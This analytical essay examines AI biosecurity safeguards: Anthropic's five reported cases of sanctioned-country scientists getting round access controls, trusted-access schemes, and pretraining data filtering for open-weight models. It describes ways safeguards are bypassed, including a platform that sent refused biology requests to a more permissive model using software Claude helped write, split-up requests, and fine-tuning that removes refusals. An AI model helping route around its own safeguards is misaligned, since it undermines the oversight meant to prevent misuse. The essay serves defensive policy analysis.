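The users were working scientists who had bypassed the controls that block access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could endanger them.

| Case | The work | What worried Anthropic | What the classifiers did | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | The aim of the research, and a plan to do it at a military institute | Blocked the request | None |
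| 2 | Planning and analysis for research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | The plan could produce a virus with pandemic potential | Left the work alone on weaker models | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 |
| 3 | A grant application about how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | The findings could help someone strengthen a virus as well as weaken it | Did not block it | Opus 5 |
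| 4 | A catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them, aimed at new painkillers | Some of the toxins paralyse, and a state programme supported the work | Mostly did not block it | None |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research programme | The user wanted progress reports to stay vague about which toxins and proteins were involved | Mostly did not block it | None |

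Several news outlets wrote in headlines that Anthropic had "blocked" the research, including ABC News in *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026). That fits the grant application in the first case. In the other four, Claude did much of what the scientists asked, and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards.

The chikungunya request reached a classifier in May 2026. It concerned an application to do *gain-of-function* research, which alters an organism to give it a new or enhanced property. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Although the classifier blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic's staff kept investigating because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

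Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and other models. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days. Anthropic later found that when Claude would refuse a biology request, the platform sent it to a more permissive model. Claude had written much of the software that did this, which the developer had presented as a remedy for over-refusal. Claude had also helped edit written work from the chikungunya project, which had evidently gone beyond a funding proposal.

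Gounder (2026), a physician and journalist, notes in the analysis *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not name the competing model or say whether it had answered. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much the original block achieved.

### Weaker models, stronger models and a filter built for novices

The scientist in the bird flu case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which lack Anthropic's strictest filters. Anthropic concludes that its safeguards forced the scientist onto weaker models, which limited the help available. That is plausible, but Anthropic mentions no failed attempt to use a stronger model, and the scientist may have chosen the weaker ones for other reasons, such as price.

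Anthropic also estimates that Claude's contribution was mainly clerical. This is hard to reconcile with its description of the work, in which Claude helped design the study, interpret data and decide which experiments to do first. Perhaps the models did these things badly. Anthropic says neither model could do biology at an expert's level, but it published no transcripts that would let others judge.

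The orthopoxvirus case is more awkward for Anthropic because the model was Opus 5. In about an hour, it drafted a whole grant application, including the central hypothesis, statistics and contingency plans. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Opus 5 is also Fable 5's fallback for biology, so a scientist like this one loses access to Anthropic's best model but can still get a detailed research plan on a sensitive virus.

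In the two toxin cases, the classifiers mostly did nothing, and Anthropic says this was by design. It had built them to stop novices from making known weapons, but the users in these cases were trained people working on new molecules that might become medicines or poisons. The company now argues that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm, because it can't reliably identify what the user intends.

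Five cases alone cannot support a conclusion this strong. A better classifier might have detected, for example, that a user was asking for deliberately vague descriptions of a toxin. But it would still have had to distinguish suspicious vagueness from the ordinary kind, because scientists leave details out of progress reports for many reasons, including secrecy about unpublished results.

### Reviewing an account instead of a message

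A classifier works within seconds, usually from a single exchange, and at worst refuses an honest user an answer. People reviewing an account take much longer and also consider what the person has asked over several weeks, which institution the work is for, how the account was created and whether it is linked to accounts the company has already banned. The user may then lose access altogether.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the five steps its team follows in this work. The team detects concerning activity through its own tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use what they have learned to improve the safeguards.

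In the orthopoxvirus case, the suspicious facts were all about the account. The account's logins led back to a network that Anthropic had already banned, and it turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. A biologist reading only the grant application would have seen a competent proposal for research on weakening a virus.

Investigators need records to do this. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic could not see the content of some traffic because it went through services that do not retain what users write. The company now describes data retention as necessary for safe access to its models in this field. Its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 serves the same purpose.

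Reviewers also need to know the science. In the bird flu case, a reviewer had to recognise that a series of reasonable questions added up to a plan for a potentially more transmissible virus, and then judge how far the plan had got. In the chikungunya case, the written work described the changes to the virus in reassuring terms, which a reviewer without training in virology might have accepted.

Even so, a pattern of warning signs proves less than it seems to. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to a weapons project, and that reviewers look for three signs, each ten times as common in those accounts as in others. If the signs are independent, the odds for an account that shows all three are

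$$\frac{1}{99{,}999} \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 \approx \frac{1}{100}$$

A chance of about 1% justifies an investigator's time, but about 99 of every 100 such accounts would belong to someone else. The signs are also rarely independent. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide both identity and location to ask Claude about anything, even statistics. If all three signs come from that one fact, they count as a single sign, and the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

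Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company did not say how many.

Account review is also slow. The investigators could not take back the finished grant application or weeks of advice on bird flu. A ban may not last, as the chikungunya case showed. Of the two measures, only a filter that acts at once can stop a user who needs just one good answer.

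### Weapons projects or risky science?

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, read the report before its release and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, as Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also saw the report in advance and took it as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens.

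Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and says the cases are not evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, but that it was concerning for a military institution to do gain-of-function work.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks it is impossible to tell from the evidence what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. He told Gounder that the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military involvement isn't proof either, since the US military funds research on infectious diseases to protect its own troops. Koblentz accepts that hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons programme,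 but it can also mean that a scientist wants the best available tool and lives in a country where it isn't offered. A second expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, interpreted the cases the same way.

Koblentz has the stronger argument about weapons, because Weber's description assumes what Anthropic says it could not establish. Weber points out that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons, but Anthropic has not said which countries the five cases involve, so the public cannot connect the cases to those programs.

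One serious reply is that scientists with honest questions may be working for a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. But this makes the conversations even less useful as evidence, because they would look the same whether or not the work served a weapons programme. To settle the matter, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and separate evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A government might have all of that, but an AI company usually has only part of it.

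Research can also be dangerous even if it isn't meant for a weapon. Koblentz is right that studying bird flu is normal, but the plan in that case was to introduce changes associated with adaptation to mammals and spread through the air. A laboratory accident with such a virus could be catastrophic whatever the scientist intended, and published results could help someone else. The evidence for this kind of danger is better because it depends on what the scientists proposed to do, not on why. The danger is still easy to overstate, however. Gounder writes that the scientist spent weeks "trying to turn H5N1 bird flu into a strain" better at spreading between people, whereas Anthropic describes a research plan in its very early phases.

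All the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had something to gain. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. The cases also support its strict biology filters and its argument for giving only vetted users the strongest biological capabilities. Anthropic did disclose several embarrassing facts, such as that Claude helped with software for avoiding its own refusals. These disclosures make the account more believable, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic selected the five cases.

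### Privacy and wrongful bans

To review accounts, a company must keep and sometimes read its customers' unpublished work, which in these cases included grant applications, experimental plans and confidential progress reports. Besides looking for rule-breakers, Anthropic hopes that what it learns will help governments. It writes that "researchers inadvertently disclose secrets that contain valuable defensive information". Some scientists who have done nothing wrong will reasonably dislike their chatbot provider serving as a source of intelligence, especially if they work in a country that the provider's government distrusts.

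Anthropic replies that it has no other way to tell legitimate users from dangerous ones in this field. It also points to its restraint in publishing the cases without names. The first argument is fairly strong for a model that can do expert research but weak for one that explains school biology. A company could limit the intrusion by keeping detailed records only for its most capable models, or only for conversations a classifier has flagged, but then it would miss patterns made up of harmless-looking messages.

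A wrongful ban is worse than a wrongful block because the user also loses every other use of the chatbot. In *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, an anonymous user complains that they lost their account after asking GPT-5.5 Pro one question and that their appeal was rejected. The user insists, "I am not making biological weapons". Nobody has verified the story, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for the ban. But a user who does not know what triggered a ban can hardly contest it, while a company that describes the trigger in detail may help attackers avoid it.

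Anthropic avoided part of this difficulty in the two toxin cases by banning the accounts for breaking its rules on location. It could establish where the users were without deciding what they intended. This reason for a ban is fairer in one sense, because the rule is public and the breach is a matter of fact. However, it would not apply to a scientist doing identical work in a country where Claude is available.

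For now, each company decides these cases by its own rules. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the scientists and publishing the cases. But he told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), for *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are being reviewed for national security risks. Such a review would not give a banned scientist anyone outside the company to appeal to.

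## GPT-Rosalind and the Life Sciences Verification Program: access for checked users

Anthropic investigated the five scientists only after they had begun using Claude. A developer can also check users beforehand and give a less restricted version of the model to those who pass, an arrangement called *trusted access*. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this for biologists in 2026. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, to answer advanced questions that ChatGPT might decline. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program applies looser filters to the company's existing models.

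### One question, two askers

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, imagines someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs this information, but an attacker might want it too. A filter that checks only the question can't tell them apart, so refusing would fail the vaccine designer and answering may help the attacker.

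Any user can claim to work on vaccines, so Wybitul wants developers to ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity document, a university affiliation or a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens.

There is also a security argument. An attacker can split a request that a chatbot would refuse into a series of ordinary-looking questions, each of which it answers. Wybitul proposes that developers refuse these in-between questions by default and let people unlock them by category. With help from specialists, the developer would sort sensitive topics by risk and attach a check to each category:

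| Risk | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Identity document |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

As the model writes an answer, the system identifies its category and looks up the user's credentials. A user without the required credentials gets a message explaining which check to complete. If the category is unclear, the system can let the model finish, log the exchange and review the answer before showing it.

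An identity check costs less than $2 per person, and Wybitul expects it mainly to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. A biosafety certificate is stronger evidence because the holder has shown they can handle dangerous material responsibly.

Wybitul argues that offering a check for questions a developer already refuses can only help users, who can either accept the refusal as before or prove who they are. Requiring a check for questions the chatbot now answers is harder to justify because it inconveniences honest people. Using Anthropic's data about how people use Claude, Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring a check for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

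The check would affect some people much more than that average suggests, because virologists would meet it constantly and programmers never would. Those who could pass it would lose a few minutes once, but a scientist in a country that issues no suitable certificate would in effect be refused access.

### How good does the check have to be?

The earlier rule for when a classifier should block a question also shows what checking users can achieve. Suppose that one in 10,000 detailed virology questions comes from an attacker. If a missed danger is 100,000 times as bad as a wrong block, as in the earlier invented example, a developer should block any question with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, which includes all of these.

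Now suppose the developer introduces a check that 80% of the honest scientists pass but only 1% of the attackers do. If everyone asks the same number of questions, the odds that a question from a checked user is dangerous are

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times \frac{0.01}{0.80} \approx \frac{1}{800{,}000}$$

The developer should now answer honest scientists who pass the check. But the 20% who can't pass are left in a group with nearly all the attackers, and the chance that a question from that group comes from an attacker rises to about one in 2,000. A good check therefore makes people who can't pass it look more suspicious, which gives the developer a reason to be stricter with them.

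The benefit also depends on how much the developer unlocks. If an attacker could do ten times as much damage with the less restricted model, the threshold would fall to about one in a million, and the developer should go back to blocking. The 1% figure matters most here, and it is the hardest to estimate because attackers who pass a check hide their intentions.

### GPT-Rosalind-5.5: no automatic block

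OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026) describes a model for research in biology, drug discovery and medicine. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data and offered it as a research preview to approved organisations.

The extra training made the model somewhat better at biology. On a test of how changes to real laboratory protocols affect the results, it scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. It also matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all of OpenAI's tests of biological and chemical risk except virology troubleshooting, which OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do. OpenAI classified both models as High rather than Critical.

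The larger change is that OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and does not run the automated monitors that would block a risky answer as the model writes it. This should help working scientists considerably, since OpenAI's filters had stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine research tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. OpenAI still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it kept GPT-5.5's limits on help with hacking.

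In place of the automatic block, OpenAI relies on several measures:

- Before granting access, it reviews whether an organisation has a genuine scientific mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research and the means to control who uses it. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening.
- The organisation may admit only people with a legitimate need. It has to train them, guard against misuse by its own staff and remove anyone who no longer needs access.
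- OpenAI monitors use afterwards with classifiers, signals from accounts and, where available, review by specialists. They look for weapons work and for activity that doesn't match the purpose OpenAI approved.
- The contract adds security requirements. If something looks wrong, OpenAI can ask for an explanation, narrow the organisation's access or withdraw it.

OpenAI has a separate access route for selected government bodies that work on public health preparedness, biosafety or defence against biological attack. These users may have some of the best reasons to ask alarming questions, since they need to understand something about how a threat would work in order to assess it.

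The review of a customer's purpose is the most useful part of this design because it gives OpenAI a stated purpose to compare questions with, which an ordinary filter lacks. If a company that joined to develop cancer drugs starts asking how a respiratory virus spreads, a reviewer can see the mismatch even though each question is reasonable on its own. The comparison is much less informative for a virology institute, whose approved purpose might cover such questions.

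The weakness of this arrangement is that, without an automatic block, only the model's own refusals can stop a dangerous request immediately. OpenAI's card gives no figure for how often GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses such requests. If its refusals weakened, as those of an early GPT-6.2 Astra did, no filter would block the requests it failed to refuse.

OpenAI's earlier, more modest scheme, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, let selected institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocked anything associated with weapons. Institutions needed an existing service agreement and had to apply through their OpenAI account representative, which ruled out most people without a large employer.

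### Anthropic's programme: the same model with looser filters

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it intended to give select researchers the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. Its Life Sciences Verification Program instead gives professionals what Anthropic calls "a refined set of safeguards more permissive for biology-related work". Participants can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with these safeguards.

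Mythos and Fable have the same weights, so Anthropic can give users access to the model's biology knowledge by changing the filters, without training a new model. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic designed the programme's safeguards around professional research and development and left all other safeguards in place. Users admitted to the programme therefore don't get help with hacking, for which Anthropic has a separate verification scheme.

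Access could make a large difference to a biologist. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 targets, a common early step in making a drug and one that public users of Fable 5.1 could not get help with. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly 50% worked, compared with the typical 10% to 15%.

Access to less restricted Opus models may matter almost as much. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on a later 24-hour test of protein design, the new Mythos model scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. On this kind of work, much of a laboratory's gain may therefore come from the looser filter rather than the stronger model. The programme presumably still applies some filters, so participants might not get all of that benefit.

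Anthropic set up the programme with the US government. On 27 August, it said it had enrolled the first participants and that other biologists and chemists could use only Opus models for now. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government to admit other organisations in the US and abroad. By 9 November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared, the company had expanded the programme, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply.

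As of December, Anthropic described those with access to Mythos 5.2 as "a set of vetted organizations", which could mean ten laboratories or several hundred. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of customers, rejections or withdrawals either, so readers can't tell from these documents how many scientists either scheme has helped.

Professional biologists, who had the most to gain from the model, waited longest. Anthropic announced its first participants 11 weeks after launching Fable 5, and the wider programme followed within five months of the launch. Students and patients waited about eight weeks for the improved public filter.

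### How the two schemes differ

| | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A separate model with extra life-science training | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with different filters |
| Who can apply | Research organisations and selected government bodies | Life-science professionals and biomedical organisations |
| What opens | Sophisticated biology, including dual-use work | Professional research and development |
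| What stays closed | Malicious weapons requests, harmful hacking | Safeguards outside the life sciences, and some within them |
| Automatic blocking | None | Filters remain but allow more biology |
| Monitoring | Depends on how the customer uses the model | 30 days of stored requests and answers by default |
| US government's role | Not a partner in the scheme, though government bodies can be customers | Partner in setting up access |

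Removing the automatic block, as GPT-Rosalind does, lets a scientist run a long analysis without a filter stopping it halfway through, but it also removes an obstacle for anyone who steals that scientist's password. Anthropic's programme loosens the block instead, so a filter may still stop a scientist by mistake, but it can also stop someone using a stolen account.

Another advantage of OpenAI's separate model is that someone who defeats ChatGPT's safeguards reaches only GPT-5.5, without Rosalind's additional training. Defeating Fable's safeguards gives access to everything Mythos can do. The advantage is small in this case because GPT-5.5 already has most of the same knowledge and is better than Rosalind at troubleshooting virology. Wybitul considered a stronger version, in which the public model would lack the restricted knowledge altogether, but judged it impractical because a developer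 might have to maintain dozens of models.

The schemes also set less precise limits on what approved users can access than *BioTIER*, which would keep its Catastrophe Avoidance tier closed even to most verified researchers. OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind's biological limit as covering malicious requests that would enable a weapon, so an approved user might get an answer on a topic in that tier by asking in a professional manner.

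### Small laboratories, students and researchers abroad

OpenAI asks its customers for role-based access controls, administrators and safeguards against misuse by insiders. A pharmaceutical company has departments for this work, but a university group of four may have only a postdoctoral researcher who looks after a shared computer. The requirements are reasonable, since a careless customer could expose the model to anyone, but they select for administrative capacity at least as much as for trustworthiness. There is also no obvious way for a student without an affiliated project to get access.

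In August, Anthropic used a lighter check when it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. The head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution verifies their own position and then adds the other members. A developer could use the same method for moderately sensitive biology and make the head of the laboratory responsible for the group. This would work well for doctoral students but not for independent researchers.

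For researchers outside the United States, access can also depend on a foreign government. When the US government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. Wybitul recognises that certificates available only in some countries would exclude legitimate scientists, and suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve people manually in the meantime. Manual approval would help a well-known institute in Nairobi or São Paulo more than a new one, because someone in California has to be able to judge the evidence.

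In the short run, as defenders of these schemes can argue, an unverified biologist is no worse off than before. Over several years the effect could be worse, because if the best-funded laboratories have their own access, the developer hears fewer complaints from important customers about the public filter and has less reason to improve it. This hasn't happened so far at Anthropic, which kept reducing mistaken blocks while it built its programme.

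### Credentials and intentions

Wybitul defines the missing context as who made a request and for what purpose. An identity document or a biosafety certificate establishes only who made it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the work of the scientists in Anthropic's September report could have supported biological weapons development. They were real scientists, and several could probably have produced impressive qualifications. They would have failed a location check, but that check would not have shown what their research was for.

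A state weapons programme is especially hard to screen out because it can provide real laboratories, degrees and a plausible medical project. Limiting access to organisations in friendly countries reduces this risk, which is probably one reason a government is involved in Anthropic's scheme. However, it also excludes every honest researcher in other countries.

Checks are more useful against people without such backing. A lone attacker would have to join an approved organisation, persuade a colleague to share access or steal an account, and each leaves traces. Being identifiable may also deter someone who would have asked anonymously. A check can therefore be worthwhile without revealing intentions, but a developer should be slower to trust it when it worries about well-funded teams, as Anthropic does with Fable.

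### Stolen accounts and insiders

Once an organisation has access, the safeguard also depends on its least reliable employee and its weakest password. OpenAI requires customers to manage this risk, and can detect some signs of trouble itself, such as activity that doesn't fit the approved project. But according to OpenAI's card for the model, the review process depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information OpenAI has.

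Anthropic's 30 days of records give investigators more information, but Wybitul warns that linking people's identities to their questions creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A drug company might worry that a competitor will learn which target it is working on, and a scientist might worry that a government will learn the same thing.

To address these worries, Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records on infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This works well against a stolen account or a rogue employee, because the organisation wants to catch them and knows what its people are supposed to be doing. It is much weaker if the organisation itself is the problem, since a laboratory with a hidden purpose would be reviewing its own conversations.

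Trusted people also account for a lot of unfiltered use. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that contractors had about 133 million exchanges without the biology classifiers over 11 months.

### Who checks the checkers?

A developer that runs a trusted access scheme decides both how dangerous its model is and who can be trusted with it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* criticizes the first of these decisions for Mythos 5.1, focusing on Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks. It notes that the company gave outside testers a near-final version to examine for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. It argues that one is warranted because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and was less confident in its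 conclusion than before.

The US government's involvement provides some outside scrutiny of the second decision, though the government has its own interests in which countries' scientists get the best tools. The companies could easily be more open by publishing how many organisations applied, how many they accepted, how long decisions took and how often they withdrew access, broken down by country and size of organisation. Those totals would be of little use to an attacker, and they would show whether small and foreign laboratories are getting access.

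## Filtered training data and open-weight models

Developers can check users only while they run the model themselves. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get the account checks, monitoring or classifiers, and the developer can't recall the copy or see how it is used. The model still has the refusals it learned in training, but its new owner can weaken them with further training. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models by removing documents that contain it before training.

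*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier research, further training consistently undid a model's safeguards within several hundred steps. (A step is one round of small adjustments to the weights.) Training on harmless text can also weaken safeguards, so the owner may do this without intending any harm.

### Unlearning and the WMDP test

In 2024, researchers hoped to solve this problem by deleting knowledge from finished models. Li and colleagues published an unlearning method and a set of test questions called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The questions cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself, so researchers can share them. The biology questions, WMDP-Bio, became the usual measure of whether a method had removed hazardous knowledge.

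Unlearning lowered the scores, but Jin and colleagues later undid most of the effect with further training. Anthropic got the same result when it compared an unlearning technique with the removable modules that Roland and colleagues built.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. A score in the forties after unlearning therefore doesn't show on its own whether a model knows almost nothing about the subject or a fair amount.

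### How Deep Ignorance filtered its documents

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each one on 550 billion tokens, first 500 billion of general web text and then 50 billion with more instructional and specialised material. They used the full collection for one model and filtered versions of it for the others.

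The full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier checks the rest and removes those it labels hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues trained this classifier on nearly 200,000 examples of hazardous biology, general biology and unrelated text. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

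The second stage keeps a lot of harmless text from being discarded. In the specialised material, the word list flagged 9.36% of documents, but the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so the filter removed only 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues used only the word list on the general web text and discarded 8.42% of documents, because they preferred removing too much to missing something.

### What the filtered models knew

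O'Brien and colleagues dropped the WMDP-Bio questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each choice without seeing the others, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. When the models could compare the choices, filtering still lowered their scores, though less than *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of hazardous subjects.

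The filter had little effect on general knowledge, everyday reasoning, or school and college biology, so pupils and most patients would probably lose little. However, O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their measure of harmless biology because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The study therefore doesn't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to a medical student revising virology, and the difference could be large.

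The models were also small and answered only about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly before filtering. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the related science left in its training data.

### How long the ignorance lasted

To test whether the effect would last, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. This was more than ten times as much training as earlier protections had withstood. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien writes that the filtered models' scores can improve but stay well below those of the unfiltered model. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

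O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone able to run a hundred can usually run thousands. They expect finding good training text to be harder. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP and its data, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. That difficulty would probably stop a lone novice, but it would do less to stop a state laboratory, which already employs people who know the literature.

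The filter also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models lacked the facts but did well when given the abstract, so a filtered model with web search could look up some of what the filter had removed.

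O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the user could have run the same search, so the model adds little. That is reasonable for a single fact on one page, but less convincing for an agent like ChatGPT agent, whose main advantage in SecureBio's tests was finding and combining scattered publications. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using hazardous information in the prompt, but no combination of defences resisted every attack in the study.

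The same limitation could be useful for a closed model. A developer could train one model without the hazardous documents and let verified scientists consult them through a separate database. Someone who got past the public model's safeguards would then get much less hazardous information, and the developer wouldn't have to maintain a second model for trusted users.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about the subject. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

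### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data.

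Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing would score 25%:

$$\frac{(33.7 - 25) - (30.8 - 25)}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, which is encouraging about side effects. But the filtered model still had two-thirds of the unfiltered model's limited dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment shows little about models that know the subject well. Chen and colleagues left testing whether the effect survives further training to later work.

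They also found that a filter can do well in testing and then fail. Of their classifiers, a large model that followed written instructions was the most accurate on artificial examples. But when they used it as a second check on real documents, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions. They suspect the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. If so, a developer can't be sure a filter works without training a model on the filtered data, which is expensive.

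When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study from Anthropic and Stanford, tries to reduce this loss by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. A textbook chapter can then lose a few sentences and keep the rest. For the same reduction in unwanted ability, this method kept more of the useful knowledge than removing whole documents did. The researchers tested it on medical knowledge, though, and hazardous virology may be harder to separate from ordinary virology than medicine is from other subjects.

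With the removable modules, a developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through its own service. According to Anthropic, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the data, and the deletion held up about as well under later training.

### What developers have filtered in released models

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to the model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company reused existing filters to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

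To examine what a malicious owner might turn the models into, OpenAI trained a version for *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* to be as good as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with access to the web. That version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below High, and added at most a little to what other open-weight models could do in biology. This test is more useful for an open-weight release than counting refusals, because it assumes that the safeguards will be removed. But it measures the finished model, and OpenAI published no unfiltered version for comparison, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

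EleutherAI complains in *Deep Ignorance*, a post that accompanied the study, that no company that reports filtering has described its method, how much it removed or how much difference the filtering made. Stella Biderman, who came up with the idea for the study, told Fortune that companies keep quiet for competitive and copyright reasons. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said.

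The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives some indication of what knowledge remains in gpt-oss. Reflection gave 13 open-weight models 100 questions about practical laboratory work with human pathogens that could be used as weapons. All of them, including gpt-oss-120B, scored between 48.3% and 61%, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. OpenAI's filter may have removed more dangerous facts that the test doesn't cover, but it clearly left the model with some knowledge of the field.

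Beam had the highest score, 61%. In its account of safety filtering, Reflection says it removed personal data and sexual content from the training text and promises filters for individual harms in future models. It mentions no filter for hazardous biology. Reflection defends the release by arguing that Beam adds no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

In one trial, Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The many zero scores support this to some extent, but nobody worked without a model, so the trial couldn't measure how much either model helped. One Kimi user scored 56, far above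 everyone else, but the trial was too small to show whether that person was unusually able or had learned to use the model well.

Comparing each release with the models already available also has the problem OpenAI saw with ChatGPT agent, which is that small improvements add up. Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight model Inkling, recognises in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that this comparison is important but not enough by itself.

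### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a partial cut in hacking skill

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published something that had been missing from other releases, a measurement of the same model with and without filtering. The filtering concerned hacking, not biology. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general programming, and tested how often the model could exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

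| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
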